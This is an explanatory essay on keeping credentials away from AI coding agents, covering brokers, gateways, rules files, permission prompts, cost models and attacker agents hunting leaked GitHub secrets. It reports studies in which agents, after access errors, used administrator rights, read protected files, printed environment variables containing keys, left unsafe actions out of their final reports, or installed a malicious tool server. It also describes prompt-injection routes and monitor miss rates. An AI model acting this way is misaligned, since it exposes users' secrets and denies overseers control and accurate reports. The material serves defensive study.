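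Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a similar loss at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in its own directory, and the operating system gave it special permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

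The compiler had one permission from its user and another from the company, but no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two permissions, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference to one file that also carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had one.

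CapSeal's handles are capabilities of this kind, but they help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler's fixed code would always have used the statistics capability for statistics, whereas a language model chooses between its handles based on everything in its context, including the attacker's text. If it has a handle for refunds, the attacker can use the planted comment to tell it to use that one. It is safest not to give the payment-test session a refund handle.

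*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines that controls how permissions pass between agents. An agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add to them, and a token works only for the agent that received it. In the paper's own scenarios, the broker blocked a confused deputy attack, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges and a compromised sub-agent, all of which succeeded without it. But an attacker who takes over an agent can still do whatever that agent's token permits.

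Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored the risk from eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, the highest remaining, because a key that permits refunds still permits them when it is stored in a vault. These scores are their own judgments, not measurements, but a vendor has little reason to understate how much its product helps.

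### Narrow scopes and short lives

The service that issues a key can limit its scope, meaning what the key can do. If the payment company offers a key that can only create test charges, the planted comment can't cause a refund, because the company will refuse it. This protection doesn't depend on the agent or on the broker's rules.

Some services offer only broad keys, so the broker or a gateway in front of it has to impose the limits. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) designs such a system for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. Tool servers hold the credentials and never return them, and the agent has no direct route to the Kubernetes control interface.

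Every action passes through a gateway that checks the details of a request as well as its type. For example, an agent may change how many copies of a program are running, but it may not set the number to zero, which would shut the program down. Kubernetes also checks this rule, so it still applies if someone steals a token and bypasses the gateway. A similar rule in the shop might allow refunds up to 20 dollars and send anything larger to the developer. An attacker could still request many small refunds, so the rule would also need a daily limit.

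The design also deals with users who try to do more through the agent than they could do themselves. The gateway issues a token that names both the user and the agent, and a tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. This would stop a junior employee from using a powerful agent to change the shop's prices. It wouldn't stop the fraudulent refund, because the developer whose session the attacker hijacked is allowed to issue refunds. Podala Narasimha argues for the design through worked examples and didn't test any of it experimentally. The paper also accepts that a permitted action may still be harmful.

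Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a secret leaks despite the broker, perhaps through a log file. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has it until somebody revokes it. A token that is valid for an hour and leaks at a random moment has half an hour left on average. That is plenty of time for an automated attack, but a token found in last month's transcript will have expired. Short lifetimes don't prevent misuse through the broker, because the broker keeps renewing the credential for as long as the agent is allowed to use it.

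Permission to use the broker can also be short-lived. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the agent's virtual machine a limited token for each session. Revoking that token doesn't require changing the user's login.

### What comes back in the reply

The payment company's reply could contain the key. Some services include the failed request and its headers in their error messages, much as the echo services in Corvic's test do by design. The broker can easily filter these messages because it has the exact value to look for. But exact matching would miss a login token that the service has just issued. CapSeal reduces the risk by removing credentials from web replies and limiting the length of SSH output.

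A key can also leak if it is part of the web address, because programs routinely write addresses to logs and error messages. Corvic would have to put the key there to repair the FRED connector. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing such keys from logs, along with authorization headers, cookies and web addresses that grant access by themselves.

A developer may also want to protect other data in the reply. If a broker holds the database password and runs the agent's queries, the shop can keep a promise that no outside company will hold the password. But the customer records in the results still enter the agent's context and go to the provider. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tools that return logs and events remove personal data as well as keys before the agent receives anything.

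### When the secret is the material

A broker helps when a task only needs the result of using a secret, such as a successful login, but not when the agent has to work on the secret itself. If the test key is one character short, for example, the agent can see that the payment company rejected the key but can't see the mistake, as when it is denied access to `.env`.

The broker could report the key's length and prefix, but it wouldn't be safe to let the agent ask any yes-or-no question about the key. The random part has 62¹⁶ possible values, or about 2⁹⁵·³, and each question can halve the number that remain, so the agent could work out the whole key with 96 questions.

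Moving a key into a broker can also prevent the agent from fixing a fault. The FRED connector failed because of one wrong setting. A coding agent could normally find and correct such a mistake in a project's configuration file, but this setting was in the vault, and the agent's code received only the error message. A person with access to the vault has to correct it.

Confidential source code has the same problem. Roy's build broker suits work on the code around the protected modules, but an agent fixing an equation inside one of them has to see the equation.

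## What happens when safety depends on careful operators or careful models?

If an agent has to see a secret to do its work, safety depends on how the model behaves and how closely a person supervises it. The same applies to a denied file if the developer has left another route to it open.

### What agents do when an error stops them

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, tested how agents respond to ordinary errors when nobody is attacking them. They gave agents simple requests and simulated one of seven errors, such as a missing file, a missing web page or a file that the agent's account doesn't have permission to open. They call unsafe behaviour after such an error an accidental meltdown, and they graded each behaviour as low, medium or high severity. They mainly tested GPT-5, in four harnesses, and ran fewer tests on eight other models.

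In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9 percent), the agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The rate varied by error, from 10.6 percent when a software package was missing to 91.7 percent when a website refused requests because it had received too many. When the researchers applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without an error, they found one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity. The errors therefore evidently set off the unsafe behaviour.

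Two of the errors resemble a developer denying an agent access to a file. In the permission-denied scenario, the user asks for a short summary of a file that the agent's account does not have permission to read. In the protected-file scenario, the user asks for one value from a file that only an administrator may open. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 144 of the 180 permission-denied runs (80.0 percent) and 161 of the 180 protected-file runs (89.4 percent). The table shows what GPT-5 did in its 72 runs of each scenario. A single run could include several of these behaviours.

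| Medium- or high-severity behaviour | Permission denied (72 runs) | Protected file (72 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Advised the user to weaken a protection | 42 | 22 |
| Used, tried or looked for administrator rights | 22 | 44 |
| Tried to read the protected file directly | 21 | 26 |
| Changed or tried to change access permissions | 8 | 5 |
| Disclosed protected contents or other private information | 30 | 45 |

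In both scenarios, the agent could run commands as an administrator without entering a password, so the file's permissions didn't stop it from reading the contents. The user had also asked for those contents, and an agent might reasonably take that as permission to use whatever rights it had. The researchers count this as unsafe because nobody had clearly authorised it. The most common behaviour in the permission-denied runs was only advice, such as telling the user to loosen the file's permissions, which leaves the decision to the user. The 80 percent is therefore not the share of runs in which an agent exposed a secret. GPT-5 exposed private information in 30 of 72 permission-denied runs (42 percent).

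That is still a poor result for anyone relying on the agent to stop when it is denied access. If the shop's developer makes `.env` unreadable to the agent's account but leaves that account with administrator rights, the agent may well use those rights to read the file.

Taking those rights away would not have prevented the leak in one of the published runs. GPT-5.4, running in a harness called Magentic-One, failed to open the protected file. It searched the surrounding folders, read a log of earlier administrator commands and then printed all its environment variables. One of them held the command the researchers had used to create the file, including the value the user wanted, so the agent answered correctly without opening the file. The same output contained the researchers' OpenAI API key. The file's value was in the environment variables only because of how the researchers had set up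 the test, but printing those variables takes no special rights.

Jha and colleagues found that more reasoning did not stop GPT-5 from behaving unsafely. It did so at all four levels of effort they tested, and its attempts to gain extra privileges generally became more common as effort rose. Five of the 13 types of unsafe behaviour also increased steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although the researchers say they have limited evidence for a general trend. In a pilot of 80 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 53 included unsafe behaviour. The 40 runs in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal had 52 unsafe behaviours, compared with 39 in the other 40.

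Agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, including 41 percent of those that succeeded. For secrets, this omission is a separate harm, because a developer who doesn't know a key has reached the transcript has no reason to replace it.

A language model did most of the grading. It agreed with human experts on 96.5 percent of behaviour labels in a sample of 260. But when a second model checked 150 runs that the first had graded as meltdowns, the two agreed on only 82 percent. If the second model was right about every disagreement, the overall rate would be about 53 percent instead of 65. (The check left out the runs that the first model had graded as safe, so it could not find anything the first model had missed.)

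Runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer, so one possible safeguard is to stop agents after a fixed number of steps. A limit of ten steps would have prevented 20 percent of the meltdowns but cut short 10.6 percent of the successful, error-free runs. A limit of five would have prevented half of the meltdowns and cut short more than a third of the successful runs.

### A rules file and a gate

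Developers often write down what an agent may do in a file that the harness adds to its context. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a rules file with an enforced boundary. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (another coding agent, here using a DeepSeek model) worked on small software projects that each contained one of four temptations:

- A web address refuses the agent's request, and the documentation describes an older address that would work but is marked "do not use".
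- The agent's own token doesn't work, and a more powerful token sits in a file that the task doesn't need.
- Planted text tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommends an invented software package for a job that needs none.

The agents worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with a rules file that included a rule about the temptation, and with a neutral file of similar length. Each temptation had five projects, and each of the three agents had one scored run per project in each condition, making 15 runs per temptation per condition. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a program that sat between the agent and a mock online service and blocked and logged any request on a fixed list.

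Agents tried to send forbidden requests in five of the 90 runs behind the gate. Three of those runs were without the rules file and two were with it. All five used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests, seven of which came from a single run. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of the 45 runs with the neutral file, and the service refused them in three of those seven.

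The difference between three attempts and two is too small to show whether the rules file had an effect. The study also can't show how often the file would have stopped an agent by itself, because an error in Dhuri's run script put all runs with the rules file and all runs without any file behind the gate for these three temptations.

The best sign that written rules can help comes from the second temptation. Without the rules file, OpenCode used a token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, which told agents never to use a credential they hadn't received for the task, OpenCode tried a found token in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove an effect.

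Agents can also read the same rule differently. In a separate set of ordinary coding tasks, one rule required certain repeatable requests to carry a special identifier, and another told agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the identifier where the tasks hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The scores of the other three agents in that set changed by less than 2.5 points. If an instruction about secrets is equally open to interpretation, a developer can't assume it will work the same way after switching models or harnesses.

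Claude Code and Codex CLI sent no forbidden request in their 60 runs behind the gate, which looks far better than the results in *Agent Meltdowns*. One possible reason is that agents in some of Dhuri's projects had explicit notice of which route was off limits, whereas those in the earlier study saw only an error message. Dhuri's models were also newer. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

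In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested whether agents protect a secret when nobody has told them to. Gore put fake Amazon credentials in three files, `secrets.yml`, `credentials.env` and `setup.txt`, expecting agents to treat some file types more cautiously than others. An agent failed if it printed the credentials.

It is hard to tell whether a file's name matters, because the requests differed too. Gore asked for a summary of the folder containing the `.yml` file but for the full contents of the other two. The paper also reports only a combined score for these three tests and six others, most of them on prompt injection. Claude Code scored 66.7 percent and Codex 61.1 percent. Neither score changed when Gore added a commercial tool for blocking harmful content, which reacted in only one of the nine tests.

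Gore gives an example of how unreliable a model's caution can be. In one run, an agent found a security scanner among its installed skills, became suspicious and refused to open a file with planted instructions. It never repeated this in similar tests. In another test, Gore asked an agent to add a malicious tool server that its own harness couldn't use. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there.

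The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing tasks without stopping early, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance this with staying within scope (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

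### How often does a person stop a dangerous action?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which an attentive person would also approve, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. To measure attention, researchers need prompts that they know to be dangerous.

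Anthropic had a research company run such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. About 17 percent of testers rejected the command when it appeared early in the session, and about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's commands. That model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Human reviewers caught only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

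People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task, or 40 percent. They rejected the other 60 percent, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. But each person saw only about seven such prompts, so tiredness may have mattered less. The gap between the two studies suggests that no single figure describes how careful people are. Even at the better rate, someone who judged seven such prompts independently would reject all seven only about 3 percent of the time.

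Asking a reviewer for approval more often can make them less effective because they get tired, which is usually called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of which is dangerous. If the reviewer has to review all of them, and catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that, the chance of catching this one is 11 percent on average. If the harness sends the reviewer only the ten most suspicious actions, and these include the dangerous one nine times out of ten, the chance is 0.9 × 17 percent, or about 15 percent. The catch rates come from Anthropic's study, but the nine out of ten is invented.

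*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a more detailed model of how a reviewer tires, not a study of people at work. It also reports that reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent inattention may therefore be honest disagreement.

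A prompt can also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script. Similarly, a request to run the payment test wouldn't show the shop's developer whether the test will print the key.

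Many users respond by approving in bulk. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the harness to stop asking about a shell command. Apiiro found secrets stored in these saved command approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If a harness learned a user's preferences from past approvals, it might give the agent more freedom because the user was tired.

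Auto mode replaces the tired reviewer with a model, so safety again depends on how careful the model is. In Anthropic's own evaluation, the reviewing model missed 17 percent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review for high-stakes systems.

The reviewing model is meant more to control what an agent does with a secret than to keep the agent from seeing one. In the original design, the harness allows the built-in file-reading tool without consulting the reviewing model, so the agent could read `.env` and the live key would go to the provider as usual. The reviewing model is, however, meant to block a systematic search for credentials. In Anthropic's example, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The shop's payment fault also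 starts with an authentication error.

### Two cases from practice

The security company NordLayer describes a case in which no prompt seems to have stopped the agent. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords and tokens for other internal systems. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI company.

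Then the assistant started work in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It printed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it acknowledged leaking secrets and recommended replacing them.

NordLayer's own monitoring product found the case, and one case can't show how common such leaks are. The case involved two different failures. The project's instructions led to the first ten reads, so a model that did as it was told would still have leaked the file. The assistant chose the second route itself when the file was missing. A developer who had only moved the file might have triggered the same search.

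Martin Paul Eve describes the opposite case on eve.gd, in which the agent ignored a correct instruction. A colleague was using Claude through the code editor Cursor, and Claude read `.env` even though an instruction file told it not to.

Eve's solution is the password manager 1Password, which can present a virtual `.env` file without storing its contents on disk. Whenever a program tries to read the file, 1Password prompts him for approval, which he gives by touching a hardware key. He plans to approve requests when he expects the application or its tests to run, and to refuse if the agent is only looking through the folder.

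This prompt is better than most because it appears only when a program asks for the secrets, so there should be far fewer prompts. But Eve sees that he could still approve the wrong one. If the agent starts the application and a request appears, he might think he is giving the secrets to the application when he is giving them to a sub-agent. This is Roy's problem of telling the compiler's read from the agent's, and here a person has to solve it from a pop-up window each time.

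### Care once and care at every step

These results support the common security argument that a safeguard should not depend on anyone being careful. People get tired, and a model that protects a secret in one run may print it in the next. Dhuri's gate blocked the seventh request in a run the same way it blocked the first, without needing anyone to watch it.

One reply is that denial depends on care too, because somebody has to write the rules. Roy's deny list still had gaps after weeks of revision. Dhuri published the design and the analysis code before the experiment began, but still ran the gate in the wrong combination of conditions and didn't notice for more than two weeks. Dhuri's software also left API keys from four companies in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four when it listed its environment variables. The gate had no rule that covered this leak, although no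 agent used another company's key.

A developer who writes a rule has to get it right only once, and can test it with a dummy file and ask a colleague to check it. Approving permission prompts means getting each one right, often in the middle of other work, and the developer can't test in advance how attentive they will be at the fiftieth. But a wrong rule stays wrong until somebody finds the mistake, while a person who approves one bad request may refuse the next.

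Writing a permission policy in advance can protect users less than approving each action as it comes up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared participants who wrote policies with others who approved actions step by step. Among the first 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points, but the direction is fairly clear.

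This is probably because it's hard to foresee how an agent might exceed a task, whereas the people who approved actions one at a time could see each action before deciding. A secret file is an easier case, because the developer knows before the session that `.env` exists and that the agent shouldn't have the live key. Deciding whether a refund is justified is more like the tasks in the study, since nobody can list the good and bad refunds in advance. Dhuri notes the same limit on the gate, which worked because the forbidden requests could all be listed beforehand.

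Approving a plan falls between the two. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan rather than on each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they look at plans more closely. Some of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. A user can tell from a plan that an agent intends to read `.env`, but not what a test will print.

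Careful models are also useful where no rule applies. In all 30 of Dhuri's gated runs with a refused web address, the agent reported the refusal in the end, although one first tried the forbidden route. This behaviour should prevent many accidents that a developer didn't foresee, and it can limit the damage when a rule is wrong. It offers less protection against prompt injection, because an attacker can keep changing the planted text until it works.

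Developers still have to recheck a rule when the project changes. NordLayer's assistant found new secrets in a fresh copy of the project, and a rule written for the old folder might not have covered the new one. But these changes are much rarer than an agent's actions, and they usually happen when a developer is already thinking about the configuration. In the shop, the developer would have to recheck the rules when somebody adds a fourth secret or copies the project, but not every time the agent runs the payment test.

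## Which approach suits which secret and which task?

The developer's laptop probably holds other secrets besides those in the shop's `.env`. These may include a key for logging in to the shop's server, a login for a cloud account and a token for publishing software packages. The programs that use these secrets keep them in fixed folders outside any project, so a harness can recognise them by location. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* treats them as secrets by place. A `.env` file is a secret by name, because it can be in any project folder and the harness has to recognise it by its filename. The project's own programs also read it during ordinary work.

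The paper's rule is to hide secrets by location from every tool, in every mode, and never restore access. This seldom gets in the way of a task. Fixing a payment test, for example, doesn't require reading the key to the shop's server. One exception is the version control program's global settings, because hiding them makes all its commands fail. For tools that read a settings file on every call, the paper suggests hiding only the part with the credential, or leaving the file readable but protecting it from changes.

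For a project's own secret files, the paper calls access "a choice with a cost either way". In one of its cases, a change that hid credential files by name as well as by location passed a security review that covered only what the change blocked. A later review of ordinary work found that an agent started in a subfolder could no longer read the environment file at the top of the project, and that agents had lost access to the environment files of projects inside a hidden or synchronised folder. The paper therefore recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change.

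All this advice comes from one developer's experience, not measured results, and according to the paper, the developer's harness doesn't yet hide login folders from every tool. Rules that match files by name also have gaps, since a rule for `.env` may not match a backup called `.env.bak`.

### A cost model with invented numbers

To choose for `.env`, the developer has to weigh the loss from leaks against the value of the work that denial prevents. A simple model needs four quantities:

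- S is the expected loss per task from leaks if there is no defence.
- W is the value of the work lost per task when the agent can't read the file.
- d is the share of reads that denial fails to stop.
- m is the share of appearances that a filter misses.

Suppose all three secrets are still in one file, and S is $20 for the live key. Denying access to `.env` also hides the test key, which prevents some useful work, so let W be $5. Let d be 0.1 and m be 0.4. For the test key, let S be only $1, because the developer can revoke it in a minute. All these numbers are invented, although 0.4 is close to the fraction that single scanners missed in Apiiro's study.

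| Defence | Expected cost per task | Live key (S = $20) | Test key (S = $1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Filtering alone | mS | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| Denial alone | dS + W | $7.00 | $5.10 |
| Both | dmS + W | $5.80 | $5.04 |

With both defences, a secret leaks only if the agent reads it despite the denial and the filter then misses it in the output. For the live key, the expected loss from leaks is 0.1 × 0.4 × $20 = $0.80, plus the $5 of lost work. Using both defences is cheapest for the live key, and filtering alone is cheapest for the test key.

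Adding denial to a filter pays if dmS + W is less than mS. Moving the terms with S to one side gives the break-even point:

W = m(1 − d)S

The right-hand side is the loss that denial would prevent but the filter would miss. For the live key it is 0.4 × 0.9 × $20 = $7.20, so denial is worth adding if it costs less than $7.20 of work per task. For the test key it is $0.36. If denial costs $5 of work per task, it is worth adding only when S is above about $13.90.

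Denial alone is never the cheapest option in this model, because the model assumes that adding a filter loses no work. Real filters lose some through false alarms and replacements that confuse the agent. If access to the live key is already denied, adding a filter is worthwhile when it costs less than d(1 − m)S, or $1.20 of work per task. If the test key has no other defence, a filter is worthwhile when it costs less than (1 − m)S, or $0.60. Above that, the cheapest choice is to let the agent read the test key without a filter.

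The model also assumes that the two defences fail independently. In the worst case, the filter misses the key every time denial fails. The cost of using both for the live key then rises from $5.80 to $7.00, which is still below the $8.00 for filtering alone. Using both is therefore still preferable in this example, though the break-even point falls to $6.00.

Repeated appearances of the key matter more. If the live key appears three times in a task and the filter's misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Filtering alone would then cost $15.68, compared with $8.00 for a single appearance.

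Finally, the model adds up average losses. An S of $20 might mean that one task in a thousand leads to a leak that loses $20,000, and a small shop might pay well over $20 a task to avoid that risk.

### Untrusted text and a way out

S depends on the chance that an undefended task leads to a leak and on the average loss from a leak. What the agent reads and where it can send data mostly affect the chance.

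An attacker can get the live key by prompt injection only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to the key, and has some way to pass it on. Microsoft advises treating automated workflows that process untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if the agent also has secrets, tools for reading files, or outside channels. On a public project, anyone can post a bug report that such a workflow will read. The risk of theft is much lower when the agent works only on the shop's own code with the network off, though the key can still reach the provider.

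An attacker also changes d and m by looking for gaps in the defences. Microsoft's researchers found such a gap in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automated workflows. The harness removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but this protection didn't cover the built-in read tool. The agent used that tool to open a system file listing the environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

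Suppose an attack raises d from 0.1 to 0.3 and m from 0.4 to 0.9, while S stays at $20. Filtering alone would cost $18.00 per task and both defences together $10.40, which strengthens the case for denial. But if the attacker can bypass the denial nine times in ten, both defences together cost $21.20, more than filtering alone or no defence at all. A denial that is easy to bypass prevents little but loses as much work as a good one, which is a reason to test it before adopting it.

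### Revoking a key after it leaks

The loss from a leak depends heavily on whether the developer can undo it. Revoking the test key undoes the leak completely, but revoking the live key only stops further charges, and the developer still has to refund the earlier ones. A new database password keeps the thief out, but the thief still has the customer records already copied. If unpublished source code leaks, the developer has no way to revoke it.

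Even where revocation works, it has to happen before the thief uses the secret. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) described attackers searching GitHub for application secrets with ARTEX, an open-source framework of AI agents intended for authorised security testing.

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a GitGuardian article published by Help Net Security, describes the fastest case. The intruder's agent searched public GitHub, found an application's leaked secret, and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud account as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one,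 without human help.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average. An FBI alert on ARTEX says other intrusions took longer, under three hours from first targeting to privileged access. The five minutes are also counted from the start of the search, not from the leak, so the secret could have been public for years. But new leaks can also be found quickly. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by the security company Cybenari in which the fastest access to a credential planted on GitHub came after 127 seconds.

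A rough calculation shows why the speed matters. Suppose thieves are equally likely to use a leaked key at any moment, with an average delay of τ, and the developer revokes it after time T. The chance that they use it first is

1 − e^(−T/τ)

If the average delay is a day and the developer needs an hour, the chance is about 4 percent. If the average delay is five minutes, the chance is over 99.99 percent, and the developer would have to revoke the key within about 32 seconds to keep it below 10 percent. Responding within an hour, which used to prevent most of the loss, could now prevent almost none of it. These delays are again invented, and five minutes is a deliberately pessimistic average.

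Revoking the first key may also fail to end the intrusion. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the attackers' agents took further secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services from the accounts they entered, all of which need replacing too. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that a single internet address had been using stolen, still-valid application credentials to sign in to other organisations since 28 October.

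According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. A system that revokes keys automatically could react to that pattern faster than a person. But the sign-in uses a valid credential and looks like normal application activity, so failed-login alarms don't go off.

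Deleting a leaked key from the code is no substitute for revoking it. GitGuardian gave a version of ARTEX a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight, including a key that the next commit had removed. It began searching within 13 seconds, even when the instructions didn't mention credentials. (The model declined to use what it found.)

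Many owners never revoke their leaked keys. Of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its figure is consistent with Truffle Security's count of working credentials on GitHub. In the cost model, a key counts as revocable only if somebody will notice the leak and revoke the key. Expiry dates and narrow permissions limit the loss even if nobody does. Some cloud services also offer managed identities, which let an application sign in without a stored secret.

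In the Microsoft case, anyone could find the secrets. A key that has only reached the provider's logs can't be found through a public search, so the developer probably has longer to replace it. With the database password, though, the shop has already broken its promise to its customers, and revoking the password can't repair that.

### Three positions on project secrets

Joshua Hall, a developer who has built a redaction tool, wants agents to work on redacted text. In Hall's *Your Coding Agent Doesn't Need Your Secrets*, he starts from the assumption that "anything you send to an inference endpoint has zero security", meaning that a developer should expect whatever reaches the provider to leak. He proposes redacting secrets on the way out and restoring them on the way back:

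1. A program on the developer's machine scans each request to the provider and replaces every secret with a labelled placeholder, such as `REDACTED_TOKEN:3f2a`. The same secret always gets the same placeholder.
2. The program adds an instruction telling the model to treat placeholders as opaque strings and copy them exactly.
3. When the reply comes back, the program swaps each placeholder for the real value, using a table that it keeps encrypted in memory.

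Hall considers the second step essential, because otherwise the model may mistake a placeholder for a blank to fill in. He says the method works in his own tests but gives no figures. Typed placeholders did badly in *SlotGuard*'s tests, and nobody seems to have measured how much an instruction like Hall's would help. Hall also admits that the method has difficulty when the model has to modify a secret or when a placeholder is split across two pieces of a streamed reply, and that the scan produces false alarms.

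Hall's program is a proxy between the agent and the provider, but he thinks vendors should build redaction into the agent itself. Few developers run such a proxy, and Hall has to fix his whenever a provider changes its interface. A vendor could also carry the placeholders in a separate data field and train the model to respect them. A proxy changes only the traffic to the provider, so the harness still reads the real key and can write it to the transcript on disk. A harness with built-in redaction could remove the key from both the traffic and the transcript.

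Hall argues against relying on prompts and permissions because, if they fail in one percent of requests, a failure is almost certain over many requests. The same is true of a filter that misses one secret in a hundred. Restoring the real values also makes it possible for planted text to get them sent out, as with *SlotGuard*.

Others hold that the agent should never get the secret. Auth0, a company that sells login services, notes that an ignore file has no effect if a developer's own code puts a key into the prompt. It concludes that the real boundary has to be in the system's architecture, for instance in a broker. Eve (2026), in *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files*, also wants stronger ways to deny access, though he says he can't tell whether he and his colleague are being too cautious.

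Denying access to files suits a password like `shop2026`, which a filter can easily miss. But it prevents the agent from doing work that needs those files. A broker makes only some of that work possible again, and somebody has to set it up for each service.

The remaining option is to leave a project's own secret files readable so that ordinary work continues, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists as legitimate. This makes sense for a `.env` that holds only development values, where a leak would do less harm than interrupting the work, but much less sense if the agent also reads text from strangers. The developer also has to be sure that nobody has since added a more valuable secret to the file.

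People who hold these positions often have different secrets in mind. Hall worries mainly about the provider and expects good detection, which means a low m. People who would never expose a secret are usually thinking of one with a high S. The case for readable files depends on a high W and a low S. A developer could therefore reasonably take all three positions within one project.

### The shop's three secrets

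The table applies the cost model to each secret, again with d = 0.1, m = 0.4 and invented values for S and W. It assumes the developer has split `.env`, so denying access to one secret doesn't hide the others.

| Secret and task | S | W | Filtering alone | Denial and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test key, payment fault | $1 | $5 | $0.40 | $5.04 |
| Live key, payment fault | $20 | $0 | $8.00 | $0.80 |
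| Database password, payment fault | $50 | $0 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Database password, database fault | $50 | $30 | $20.00 | $32.00 |
| Database password, database fault, with a broker | $50 | $3 | $20.00 | $5.00 |

The test key should stay where the payment test can read it, and a filter should replace it in the output with a fake key in the same format. If the filter interferes with the task, the developer can let the agent see the real key and switch to a new one afterwards.

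A payment test doesn't use the live key, so denying the agent access to it doesn't hinder the test and is worthwhile however small S is. The most reliable way to do this is to keep the key off the laptop and store it only on the server that charges customers. The agent then can't check whether somebody has mixed up the two keys. If a later task involves real charges, a broker with a narrow limit on what it will send is safer than putting the key back on the laptop.

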